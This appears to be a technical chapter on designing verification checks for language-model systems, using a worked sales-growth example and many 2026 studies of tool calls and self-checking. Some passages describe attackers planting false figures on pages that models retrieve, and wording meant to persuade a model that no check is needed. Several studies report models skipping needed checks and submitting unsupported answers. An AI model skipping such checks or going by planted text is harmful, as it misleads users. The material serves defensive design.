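A system might skip checks on pages in the style of official reports because their error rate last year was 0.1%, which is below the break-even point. Skipping the checks makes these pages attractive to an attacker, who can put a false figure on one, and last year's error rate won't reflect it. The attacker will also prefer claims with a large L and, where possible, claims that the check is bad at catching. Multiplying an average p by an average d and an average L then understates the danger, because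 the false claims cluster where L is largest. The share of false documents in a collection doesn't reveal p either, because planted documents can turn up in searches far more often than that share suggests, as they did in the Salesforce experiment.

Random checks look like a cheap way out. Let the system check a fraction q of the claims, and let the attacker gain G whenever the system believes a planted claim and pay K for each attempt. The attacker's expected profit is G·(1 − q·d) − K, which is negative only if

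q > (1 − K/G) / d

For G = $200, K = $50 and d = 0.9, the system would have to check more than 83% of the claims to make the attack unprofitable. For K = $5 the formula gives 108%, so even checking every claim would leave the attack profitable. One planted page can reach many systems and users, which keeps K per attempt low. Random checks remain useful for estimating how often honest sources err, but they won't deter this kind of attacker.

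When somebody could profit from falsifying a claim, it is safer to work from the break-even point, p\*, than from an estimate of p. The developer calculates p\* from the other five values and asks whether an attacker could push the share of false claims above it. When p\* is 0.8%, an attacker almost always could.

### Leaving the choice to the model

Many systems apply no such rule. They give the model a tool and let it choose. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how good these choices are. They gave each task x to a model twice, once without the tool and once with orders to use it, and scored both answers between 0 and 1. A model needs the tool if its score without it, s_NT(x), is below an acceptable level. The utility of the call is the difference that the tool makes:

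Δ(x) = s_AT(x) − s_NT(x)

where s_AT(x) is the score with the tool. Affordability, the third part of their framework, compares this gain with the price of the call. If the budget allows K calls, the best use of it is the K tasks with the largest positive Δ. Since no score exceeds 1, Δ(x) can never be larger than 1 − s_NT(x). A model that solves a task perfectly on its own can't gain from a call, but it can lose. Like the decision rule, Δ sets the errors that a call prevents against the errors that it introduces.

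A third run let the model choose whether to use a calculator, which was free and accurate. The table shows the results for 1,000 products of two to seven numbers.

| Model | Correct without calculator | Correct with free choice | Called the calculator | A call would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 100% | 66% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 100% | 61% | 10% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 78% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
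| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 42% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 31% | 29% | 11% | 12% |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 17% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the models called the calculator far too often, but this didn't lower their scores, because calls carried no penalty and the models could use it correctly. Mistral called it on about the right number of problems but chose the wrong ones; with the best choices it would have scored 43%. Llama failed so consistently at using the calculator that it missed even the problems it could solve without it.

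GSM-Hard is a set of harder problems, word problems with large numbers, where the model first has to work out what to calculate. Six of the seven models scored lower on it when they had to use the calculator than when they had none, and only GPT-5.5 improved, from 72% to 75%. A cap of 512 tokens per answer may have hurt some longer solutions. Still, testing a growth rate is closer to GSM-Hard than to plain multiplication, because the model has to choose the formula and count the years.

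Wu and colleagues also told the models what a web search cost and how much they could spend. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they routinely overspent, and two did so even when a call cost more than $50. When the prompt stated the budget only indirectly, none of the models kept to it. A developer who writes c and L into the prompt therefore shouldn't expect the model to apply the decision rule.

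### Too many calls and too few

Wu and colleagues mostly found overuse. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found plenty of both overuse and underuse in smaller models. They had each model attempt 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a tool, and counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model failed it at least once. Then they offered the model a calculator. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

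| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Skipped it when needed | Called it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 70% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 74% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 75% | 31% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on at least 70% of the problems that they couldn't reliably solve without it. Some of these omissions did little harm, because a problem counts as needing the calculator even if the model solves it nine times out of ten. A bigger problem for developers is that a model's habits on one kind of task don't carry over to another. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator, but on factual questions it skipped a needed search 68% of the time and made an unnecessary one only 18% of the time.

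Cheng and colleagues then examined the models' activations to find the source of the mistakes. They trained one simple classifier to predict from the activations whether a model needed the tool, and another to predict whether the model would call it. On arithmetic, both worked reasonably well for most models. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions should be similar if a model calls the tool when it needs it. In the last layers, just before the model produced its first token, they were almost at right angles. The researchers also traced individual problems in two models. In most of the wrong decisions, the first classifier correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite.

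In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for six models and a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, historical dates and finding free slots in a calendar. Their classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5.

Saying that the model "knows" may overstate this result, because a classifier can find information in activations that the model never uses. Some of that information may be trivial. For example, long numbers make arithmetic hard, so a classifier that detected only their length would do well. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point, and their classifier was weaker on factual questions, where the wording gives few clues. In the six-model study, the score stayed above 0.83 even among tasks of the same difficulty level. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but each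 level still mixes 15 kinds of task, some of which need a tool more often than others.

The bigger problem for retrieved claims is that both classifiers predict only whether the model can do a task alone, not whether a page is false. A good model can work out 1.3^(1/2) − 1 without help, so a classifier of this kind might well rate the sales question as easy and predict that no tool call is needed, even though one is needed to check the page's "24% a year".

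### Why models call too much

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) propose two causes of unnecessary tool calls. One is that models misjudge what they know. The researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each mathematical question without tools and measured the model's knowledge by the share that were correct. A model that judged its knowledge accurately would make fewer calls as this share rose, but the number of calls hardly changed. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question even where more than 90% of its unaided answers were correct.

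The other proposed cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. Zeng and colleagues explain this with a condition for when a call is worthwhile:

P(correct | tool) − P(correct | no tool) > (λ/R)·(C_tool − C_none)

Here R is the reward for a correct answer, C_tool and C_none are the costs of answering with and without the tool, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If only the final answer counts, λ is zero and any improvement justifies a call. This formula is the decision rule for the special case L = M = R. A check raises the chance of being right by p·d − (1 − p)·f, and this increase times R must exceed the cost. A developer who considers accepting a falsehood worse than rejecting a truth needs the general rule, which allows L and M to differ.

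A third explanation comes from Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose paper is also called *To Call or Not to Call*. They isolated one group of features in the activations that accompanies tool calls and another that accompanies requests to the user for more information. With m for the average strength of the first group minus that of the second, they fitted

P(call) = σ(β·m + β₀)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When the two groups are equally strong, m is zero, and a model without a bias (β₀ = 0) would call half the time. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability was 89%. All six models in the study leaned towards calling in this way. The result depends on the assumption that equal average strength means equal evidence, which is debatable, but it held in 34 of 36 versions of the analysis with different settings.

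The bias was already present in the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-4B, before any reward training, so rewards for correct answers can't be its only cause in that model. They may well make it worse, though.

None of these explanations accounts for the Llama models that skipped the calculator on three quarters of the problems where they needed it. The explanations also concern calls that a model makes to get an answer. A check comes later, when the model already has an answer or a page has supplied one, and the experiments show that models run too few checks.

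### Answers given when the evidence was one call away

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) built a task in which a missing check is easy to recognise. The model gets a table of five candidates and a rule, such as that a candidate qualifies only if every field contains YES. One field of one candidate is marked as not supplied. The model is told that this means unknown, not false, and that it may make one query for the missing value. It then either names a candidate as established or answers that none is. If it names one while the missing value could still change the result, the claim is unsupported, even if it turns out to be right.

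In one setup with Qwen3-32B, 33 of 512 first responses (6.4%) contained an unsupported claim. In one setup with Gemma 4, none did, because the model made the query all 512 times. The setups also differed in prompt format and other details, so these results don't show that one model family runs checks more reliably than the other. Each prompt ran twice with different random seeds, and 29 of the 31 prompts that led Qwen to an unsupported claim did so only once. Testing each question only once will therefore miss many of those on which a model sometimes skips the check.

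Bronder restored the conversation at each of the 33 claims and continued it with different tool responses. Qwen withdrew all 33 claims when the response contained a value that ruled the candidate out, and kept all 33 when the value confirmed the candidate. A response of the same length and format but with no value changed none of the claims, so the extra turn alone had no effect on them.

In a separate experiment with 64 cases, a program outside the model decided when to make the query. After the model gave its final answer, the program tried every permitted value in the empty field and worked out the correct result for each. If the result depended on the missing value and the model had named a candidate anyway, the program made the query and passed the value to the model. This added 21 calls. The model corrected the ten claims that were wrong and kept the 11 that were right by luck, which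 raised the number of correct answers from 54 to 64. The share of wrong claims was this high because the cases were designed so that the missing value could make the model's guess either right or wrong.

The program didn't need the correct answer because it only compared the strength of the claim with the evidence in the conversation. It did need information about which value was missing and how the result depended on it, which is easy to provide for a table the experimenter built and much harder for a web page. Bronder also didn't measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessarily in ordinary use. In 30 of 32 control cases with complete information, the program supplied redundant evidence by design. All 32 answers stayed correct, which shows only that the extra evidence did no harm in those cases.

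The software surrounding the model can run a similar check on derived claims. When a draft answer contains a sales growth rate, the software can search the log for a program run that used the two sales figures it is based on. If it finds no such run, it can start one before the user sees the answer.

### Optional and compulsory checks

Bronder's program supplied the missing evidence itself, whereas *When Tools Lie* tested a milder requirement, in which the system only told the model to review its work. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 mathematical problems with tools, while a hidden program replaced one tool return per problem with a wrong value. The paper compared four policies. The first had no verification. Under the second, the system answered every first solution with an instruction to review the reasoning, the tool use and the result. The other two offered the model a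 verifier that it was free to ignore. In one, the verifier was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed value. In the other, it was a tool that tested the value by another mathematical route, such as putting a root back into its equation.

| Policy | Haiku correct | Sonnet correct | Checked | Correct if checked | Correct if not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 72.4% | 81.5% | – | – | – |
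| Compulsory review | 100% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% | 100% (5 of 5) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 100% | 35.3% |
| Optional second method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% | 95.1% | 42.9% |

The last three columns combine both models. They allowed Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi to split the chance of success S according to whether a check C took place:

P(S) = P(C)·P(S | C) + P(not C)·P(S | not C)

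For the optional reviewer, overall accuracy is 0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353, or about 0.80. All the errors came from the 17 trials without a check. Checks here include any recalculation the models did on their own. They called the fresh reviewer itself in only 7 of 54 trials and the second method in 19 of 55.

In one problem, Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3. The correct answer is 104/3, but the tool returned 156/5. When the reviewer was optional, Haiku submitted 156/5 without consulting it. Under the compulsory policy, Haiku first submitted the same wrong value, but after the instruction it worked out the integral by hand, noticed the mismatch and corrected its answer.

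The test's design made the perfect score for compulsory review easier to achieve. The problems could be solved without the tool, and only one tool return per problem was wrong, so the error disappeared when a model called the tool again. In 11 of the 55 compulsory trials, the model got the correct value just by repeating the identical call. In the overreliance study, the faulty code executor distorted every repeated call too, and a prompt to verify helped much less. Sonnet's improvement also falls just short of statistical significance.

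The table also does not show that the optional reviewer would reach 100% if the system called it every time. The models chose when to check, and they may have checked mainly when the error was easy to see. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge this and suggest a test in which the verifier always runs.

At first sight the two experiments conflict, because an extra turn repaired every answer in one and none in the other. The difference lies in what the model could do with the turn. Claude could redo an integral and so produce new evidence, while Qwen could not deduce the missing field from anything in front of it. An instruction to look again should therefore help with a derived claim if the model uses the turn to run a calculation. It can't help with an unsupported sales figure unless the model can also fetch a better source. (Even a model that does check its own work may do so badly,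 which is a separate problem.)

### Four ways to trigger a check

A developer can ask the model to check, write code that starts the check, train the model to start it, or read a signal from the model's activations.

| Trigger | What it requires | Main weakness for retrieved claims |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few sentences of text | The model may ignore it or apply it everywhere |
| Fixed rule in the surrounding software | A way to recognise claims that a program can test | It misses claims in unexpected wording |
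| Trained policy | Access to the model's weights, and training examples | It reflects the error rates of the training data |
| Internal signal | Access to activations, and labelled examples | Existing signals track the difficulty of the task |

Prompting is the easiest option but the least precise. In their six-model study, Sun and colleagues tested several prompts that discouraged tool use. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive did reduce its calls, but for each call saved per task, accuracy fell by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call tools and then failed to call them.

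Shi and colleagues saw a similar swing with a single sentence that told models to ask before acting when a request lacked necessary details. Ministral-3-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 87% on requests that called for no tool, and fell from 92% to 36% on those that did. A prompt in favour of checking would push models toward using tools, presumably just as indiscriminately. Unnecessary checks are tolerable at two cents each. It is a more serious risk that the model will skip a check that matters, as the Claude models usually did when the prompt merely offered them a reviewer.

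A fixed rule starts a check whether or not the model would have chosen to run one. The software can apply it to every percentage, ratio or total in a draft answer, and the developer can set the rule from p\* and L. Text on a planted page may lead a model to conclude that no check is necessary, but it can't change the code that starts one. The text can still be worded in a way that the code doesn't detect. For example, a rule that looks for percentage signs will miss "sales grew by almost a quarter every year". A second language model can find some of these phrases, but retrieved text can influence that model too. A fixed rule will also start some useless checks, and no one has measured how many it would start on ordinary pages.

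Training can greatly reduce how often a model calls tools, with little or no loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues gave ReTool-32B pairs of responses to the same problem and trained it to prefer the one with fewer calls. Its calls fell by 82.8%, and its accuracy rose by about three points. In another experiment, they subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call. A 7B model then made 1.7 calls per problem instead of 5.1 and lost about one point of accuracy, and a 32B model went from 2.8 to 1.1 without a loss. But in the six-model study, fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce calls.

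All of this training aimed to reduce the number of calls. For checks, a reward could instead penalize the model by L for repeating a falsehood, M for rejecting a truth and c for each run, which would in effect teach it the decision rule. None of these studies tried that. Such a model would also learn the value of p in its training data, and an attacker can change p after training.

Internal signals allow finer control. Cheng and colleagues used their classifier to force a tool call when it predicted one was needed and block it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, the share of wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Sun and colleagues used a gentler method, starting the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points across six models, although the Llama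 models did not always follow the sentence.

Predicting whether a model needs a tool is easier than predicting whether the tool will help. The classifiers that Wu and colleagues trained to predict helpfulness brought little improvement. Their classifier for need improved results in most cases but lowered Mistral's score on GSM-Hard from 51% to 43%, because Mistral needed help there but the calculator often made its answers worse. These methods also require access to a model's activations, which companies that offer models over the internet rarely grant. To be useful for retrieved claims, the signal would have to indicate that a page is false. The closest result so far is the classifier from the overreliance study, which could tell correct tool returns from corrupted ones, but nobody has shown that this works for sentences on web pages.

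It is best to start with a fixed rule for checking derived figures that matter to the user, since these claims are comparatively easy to recognise and checking them takes little compute. The model can use its own judgement for the rest. When testing the system on pages known to be wrong, the developer should log for each false figure whether the check ran and whether the final answer was right. If most errors occur where no check ran, the trigger for running checks needs improving, but if most occur after a check, the fault is in the check or in how the model used the result.

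## Writing a check that does not depend on the claim

The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs even wrong programs, so a mistake in turning a problem into code goes unnoticed. Because models tend to accept program output, most of the care has to go into the steps before the program runs.

### Isolating the claim and its inputs

A check should test one claim, written out in full. The sales page gives only "24% a year", and the full claim is that sales grew at a compound rate of 24% a year over two years. "Compound" and "over two years" are interpretations, and writing them down lets somebody object to them. Here the choice between a compound rate and a simple average doesn't matter, because the simple average would also be far from 24%. When two readings lead to different verdicts, the program should calculate both.

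The next step is to list the inputs, each with its unit, precision and source. In the example, the inputs are 4.0 million, 5.2 million and two years, all from the same page. The two years are easy to leave out because the number is written as a word.

None of a check's inputs may come from the claim it tests. Suppose the page gave only the final sales and the growth rate. A model could work backwards to the starting figure, 5.2 / 1.24² ≈ 3.38 million, and "check" the growth from 3.38 to 5.2. The result would be 24% whatever the company had sold. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), a system that searches for short Python programs to test the output of language models, includes a cruder case among its initial checks, which compares the final number in a response with other numbers near the end of the same response. This can catch a copying error, but a response that gives the same wrong number twice will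 pass.

### Deciding what would refute the claim

Whoever writes the check should decide what result would refute the claim before writing any code. The sales claim fails if none of the possible growth rates rounds to 24%. Without such a rule, a model that gets 14% can still decide afterwards that the page used "a different method" and accept the figure.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar discipline on agents working in simulated apps. The paper argues that a wrong action can pass every test meant to confirm that it is right. An agent splitting a dinner bill among the guests may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled. The paper's method, BlackSwan, makes the model predict what an action will achieve, list specific ways it could be wrong, and only then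 look for evidence. The agent takes the action unless the evidence confirms one of the suspicions.

They varied two parts of the method separately. The table shows the share of difficult tasks that the agent completed.

| What the model asks | Suspicions written down before testing | Suspicions formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What has to be true? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

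Looking for failures added 5.6 points when the model had to list possible failures before testing them, and almost nothing when it didn't. Oh and colleagues suspect that a model that lists and tests them at the same time mostly lists those it is likely to dismiss.

The experiment tested the method on actions, not retrieved claims. With three of the four models, the method cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as an agent without verification. It also stopped 54.4% of the actions it examined, some of which were presumably fine, so a similar check on retrieved claims could increase false distrust. For a single growth rate, though, the few suspicions are easy to test. One of the sales figures may cover a quarter instead of a year, the two may be in different currencies, or the 24% may refer to profit. Checking the table headings in the company's report would settle all three.

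### Keeping the claimed answer out of view

If "24%" is in the model's context while it writes the program, the model may choose a formula that produces that figure. For example, the increase of 1.2 million is 23.1% of the final 5.2 million, and because both sales figures are rounded, this share could be anything from 21.4% to 24.8%. A program using this formula would confirm the page's 24%, even though the formula ignores the two-year period and divides by the final sales instead of the starting sales.

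The software around the model can prevent this by sending a fresh request that contains the question ("at what compound yearly rate did sales grow?") and the inputs, but not the claimed figure. Only after the program has run does the software compare the result with that figure. The fresh reviewer in the Claude experiments, however, received the disputed value along with the problem.

*Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies verification methods, accepts a reference only if its errors do not correlate with those of the system under test. By this standard, a second language model is external but not independent, because its errors arise in the same way. When a model checks a retrieved page, however, the page is the thing under test. A model that hasn't seen the page's figure is unlikely to repeat the author's mistake, unless a language model also wrote the page. But when two models write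 programs for the same question, both may misread a phrase such as "in two years", so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Before using the program, the model should test the formula on a case with an obvious answer. If sales go from 1 to 4 million in two years, they double each year, so the program should return 100%. Both of the wrong growth programs described earlier fail this test. The one that divides the total growth by two returns 150%, and the one that counts three years returns about 59%.

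*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much a known answer helps. In this system, a language model turns an existing mathematics problem into a program that calculates the answers to new versions of it. For versions that kept the original calculation, the program first had to reproduce the known answer. Experts then solved 209 of these new questions without seeing the code and found no errors. For versions that changed the calculation, there was no known answer to reproduce, and the experts at first rejected 566 of 2,299. The changed problems were also harder, so the missing answer can't explain the whole difference. Some of the faulty programs ran without any error message but mishandled a boundary between whole numbers and fractions, or calculated the answer for only one of a question's two readings.

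### The sales check as a program

The tolerance should come from the precision of the figures. A sales figure of 4.0, rounded to one decimal, stands for anything between 3.95 and 4.05, and 5.2 stands for anything between 5.15 and 5.25. The program works out the lowest and highest growth rates that fit:

```python
years = 2              # "in two years"
start = (3.95, 4.05)   # 4.0 million, rounded
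end = (5.15, 5.25)     # 5.2 million, rounded

low = (end[0] / start[1]) ** (1 / years) - 1
high = (end[1] / start[0]) ** (1 / years) - 1
print(round(low, 3), round(high, 3))
```

The lowest rate comes from the highest possible starting figure and the lowest possible final one, and the highest rate comes from the reverse. This works because the rate always rises with final sales and falls with starting sales. A formula without this property also needs tests between the extremes. The output is 0.128 and 0.153, so the true rate lies between 12.8% and 15.3% if the inputs are right.

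The claimed figure enters only now, in a separate step. It has a range too, since 24% stands for anything from 23.5% to 24.5%:

```python
claim = (0.235, 0.245)
print(claim[1] < low or claim[0] > high)
```

This prints `True` because the two ranges don't overlap, so the check refutes the claim. It would not refute a claim of 15%, because the whole percentages 13, 14 and 15 all fit the inputs. It therefore can't detect the error of dividing the total growth of 30% by two to get "15% a year". If the company's report gives the more precise figures of 4.00 and 5.20 million, the range narrows to between 13.9% and 14.1%, and the check refutes 15% as well.

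A tolerance chosen by feel can be too strict or too loose. If the program returns 0.1402, a test for exact equality would reject a correct "14%", while a margin of ten percentage points would accept an incorrect "24%".

The system also has to execute the program. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of algorithmic task. Running code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote code but worked out the output itself, the advantage shrank to a negligible 0.15 points. A system should therefore take the result from the interpreter's log, not from the model's prediction of the output.

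A second calculation can catch mistakes in the formula. At 24% a year, sales of 4.0 million would have reached about 6.15 million, not 5.2 million. Even with the rounding most favourable to the claim, they would have reached 3.95 × 1.235² ≈ 6.02 million, well above 5.25 million. This calculation doesn't take a root, so an error in taking the root can't affect it. But it uses the same inputs as the first calculation, so a mistyped 4.0 would affect both.

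The last step is to save a record that lets somebody else repeat the check.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Sales grew at a compound rate of 24% a year |
| Inputs | 4.0 and 5.2 million, rounded to one decimal; two years; all from the page |
| Refuted if | No possible rate rounds to 24% |
| Code | The program above and the Python version |
| Output | 0.128 to 0.153 |
| Verdict | Refuted, provided the inputs are right |

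The record should store the exact code that ran. In the audit of automated research described earlier, reviewers could not confirm a correct piece of mathematics because nothing linked the completed runs to the right version of the file. Pipelines that check whole papers need a record like this for every figure.

### What each method can prove

Recalculating a figure is one of several ways to check a claim. Each suits different claims, and a pass means something different for each.

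| Method | Example claim | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Sales grew by 14% a year | The figure agrees with the inputs |
| Substituting an answer back | x = 2 solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | This value is a solution |
| Exhaustive search | Every year has a Friday the 13th | The claim holds in all the cases searched |
| Random tests | Rounded market shares always add up to 100% | Exceptions are probably rare |
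| Symbolic algebra | (a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab | The formula holds for all values that meet the stated assumptions |
| Formal proof | n² + n + 41 is odd for every whole number n | The formal statement follows from the axioms |

Substituting an answer back is often much easier than finding it. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) trains models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The scoring program tests whether an expression is valid, uses exactly the given numbers and equals the target, all without solving the puzzle itself. With the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, it would accept 25 + 7 × 3 and reject 23 × 2. However, substitution can't show that a solution is the only one. In the quadratic equation above, both x = 2 and x = 3 pass. *Grading the Graders* distinguishes correctness, where every proposed candidate fits the condition, from completeness,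 where no candidate that fits is missing. If a page gives 2 as *the* solution, the check has to cover both.

An exhaustive search can prove a claim about a finite range by checking every case. It can also prove some claims about infinitely many cases, if someone first reduces them to a few. For example, every year in the Gregorian calendar has at least one Friday the 13th. A year can begin on any of seven weekdays and either has a leap day or doesn't, so there are only 14 possible calendars, and a program can check them all.

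Random tests are useful when the range is too large to search. For three market shares drawn at random, the rounded percentages fail to add up to 100 about a quarter of the time, so ten tries expose the false claim in the table with a probability of 94%. In general, if a claim fails in a fraction f of cases, then n independent random tests all miss the failures with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

Cheng, Liu and colleagues had no errors on their 209 questions, so with this formula they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate on new questions was below 1.4%. Random tests can easily miss rare failures. A date program that is wrong only on 29 February fails on one day in 1,461, and 300 random dates would miss the fault 81% of the time. It is better to add such boundary cases by hand, though passing them still doesn't prove the program correct.

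Symbolic algebra manipulates the formula itself instead of trying out numbers. The Python package SymPy can expand (a + b)² − (a − b)² − 4ab and get zero, which shows that the expression is zero for all values of a and b. Some simplifications are valid only under certain assumptions, and the program has to declare them. For example, √(x²) equals x only if x isn't negative, so SymPy simplifies it to x only when the program declares that x is nonnegative.

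A program can use an algebra package such as SymPy without checking the model's algebra. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, show a model looking for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. The model worked out in words that the real part was 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ, and then wrote a SymPy program that printed √(324² + 432²) = 540. The answer is correct, but it depends only on the two coefficients the model typed in. If the derivation had been wrong, the program would have printed a false maximum without any sign of an error. To test the derivation, the program would have had to start from the original expression.

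A formal proof covers the most cases of any check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The last claim in the table has a short proof. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, the product is even and adding 41 makes it odd. The proof assistant doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence on the page. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, and a person has to notice when that changes the claim. Few retrieved claims need a formal proof, and for a growth rate, recomputation and one substitution are enough.

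### How models came to hand calculations to code

Models used programs to get answers before they used them to check answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the usual method for word problems, the model reasoned in words and did the arithmetic itself. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, November 2022) instead had the model write Python statements and an interpreter calculate the result. Program of Thoughts, from the same year, was very similar. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), it used separate prompts for each benchmark, while PAL's prompts were generic.

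On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PAL raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gain was much larger on GSM-Hard, from 23.1% to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K problem with a random one of up to seven digits. They compared 25 of the written solutions with those for the original small numbers. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the error must have been in the arithmetic, which an interpreter does correctly. PAL still got 28% of GSM8K problems wrong, presumably mostly because its programs didn't fit the problems.

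*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, May 2023) added a check after the answer. The model sent its draft to a tool, here a code interpreter, then critiqued the draft based on the result and revised it, repeating this if necessary. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.5% to 78.2%. Without the interpreter, accuracy still reached 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from the model reviewing its own draft. The older model text-davinci-003 gained 2.1 points with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. On another set of word problems, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% with or without the interpreter.

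Three months later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, found a clearer benefit from code. When they asked the model to verify its answers with the interpreter, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 69.69% to 73.54%. When they asked it to verify them in words instead, accuracy was 69.29%. Verifying with code raised accuracy from 77.2% to 85.6% in number theory, but by only 0.6 points in geometry. With 16 attempts at each problem and a vote that gave verified answers more weight, the model reached 84.32%, though much of that further gain may be due to the voting.

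When the model's own check ended in "True", the answer was right 95.88% of the time. That is impressive for 2023, but about one in 24 of the answers it approved was still wrong. The model also had its own answer in its context while it wrote the check.

Laboratories then began to train models with an interpreter instead of only prompting them to use one. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a 32-billion-parameter model run code while it reasoned, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. The model also learned to repair failed programs, although the training data contained no examples of this. It scored 67.0% on AIME 2024, an American school competition, against 40.0% for a model trained to reason in text alone. On the 2025 competition the scores were 49.3% and 36.7%. The gap between the two models is more informative than their scores, which stronger models have since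 passed. The 16 models that Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested averaged 84.46% on AIME 2024.

Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model in a similar way and collected 960 responses to 60 AIME problems. Of those responses, 345 were right. Every program ran without an error in 60.6% of the right responses and 36.0% of the wrong ones, or about 209 right and 221 wrong responses. The answer was therefore correct in only 49% of the responses where all the code ran cleanly, compared with 36% of all responses, so a clean run is weak evidence that the answer is right. Error messages were sometimes more useful because they led the model to revise its program, whereas it tended to accept a result from a flawed program that ran.

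By 2026, many models run code almost by default. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on product tasks without code execution and compares the results with a separate setting that allows it. When code was available, Claude Opus 4.8 always used it on 99% of the tasks, Grok 4.5 on 95% and Kimi K3 on 94%. The code mainly replaced long series of separate tool calls, so these rates are weak evidence of whether a model would write a program to test a figure it had just read.

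### Matching a displayed number to a record

A growth rate can also be wrong because the model copied an input incorrectly. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to catch this when the answer reaches the screen. It starts from a structured record for each figure in a trusted database:

c = ⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, v\*, unit, metadata⟩

When the model uses the figure in its answer, it has to wrap the number in a tag that contains the identifier. The software that displays the answer then looks up the record and compares the displayed value v with the stored value v\*. It marks a matching number as Verified and a mismatch as Flagged. A number without a tag is Bare and gets no mark.

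In Solatorio's example, the World Bank records the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The developer or the data provider chooses the rule that determines whether these match.

| Rule | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | v equals v\* | 5.69 fails |
| Rounded | v and v\* are equal after rounding to d decimals | 5.69 passes for d = 2 |
| Alias | v times a permitted scale equals v\* | "5.2 million" matches 5,200,000 |
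| Tolerance | v is close enough to v\*, and the text contains a word such as "about" | "about 5.7" passes with a margin of 0.01 |

The rounding rule rounds both numbers, so when d = 0, a displayed 6.4 matches a record of 5.7 because both become 6. Rounding only the record and comparing the result with the displayed figure would prevent this false match.

The design protects well against text that only looks verified, because the display software alone decides which numbers get a mark. A tick or the words "verified calculation" on a planted page won't affect that decision. The model also can't get a mark for an invented number unless the number happens to match the record it points to.

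But the Verified mark shows only that two numbers agree. An exact copy of a wrong record still gets the mark, and if a developer filled the database from retrieved pages, a planted figure could get it too. Solatorio says the method guarantees agreement with a chosen source, "not ultimate truth". The comparison also ignores the rest of the sentence. A model could give the 2023 figure in a sentence about 2024, attach the 2023 record, and still get the mark. A reader who opens the details behind the mark might notice the wrong year.

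The method does not yet cover derived claims. The growth rate on the sales page has no record of its own, so it would stay Bare. Solatorio suggests that the software could calculate ratios and totals from recorded values, but leaves this to future work. Until then, an answer could mark 4.0 and 5.2 but leave the 24% between them unmarked.

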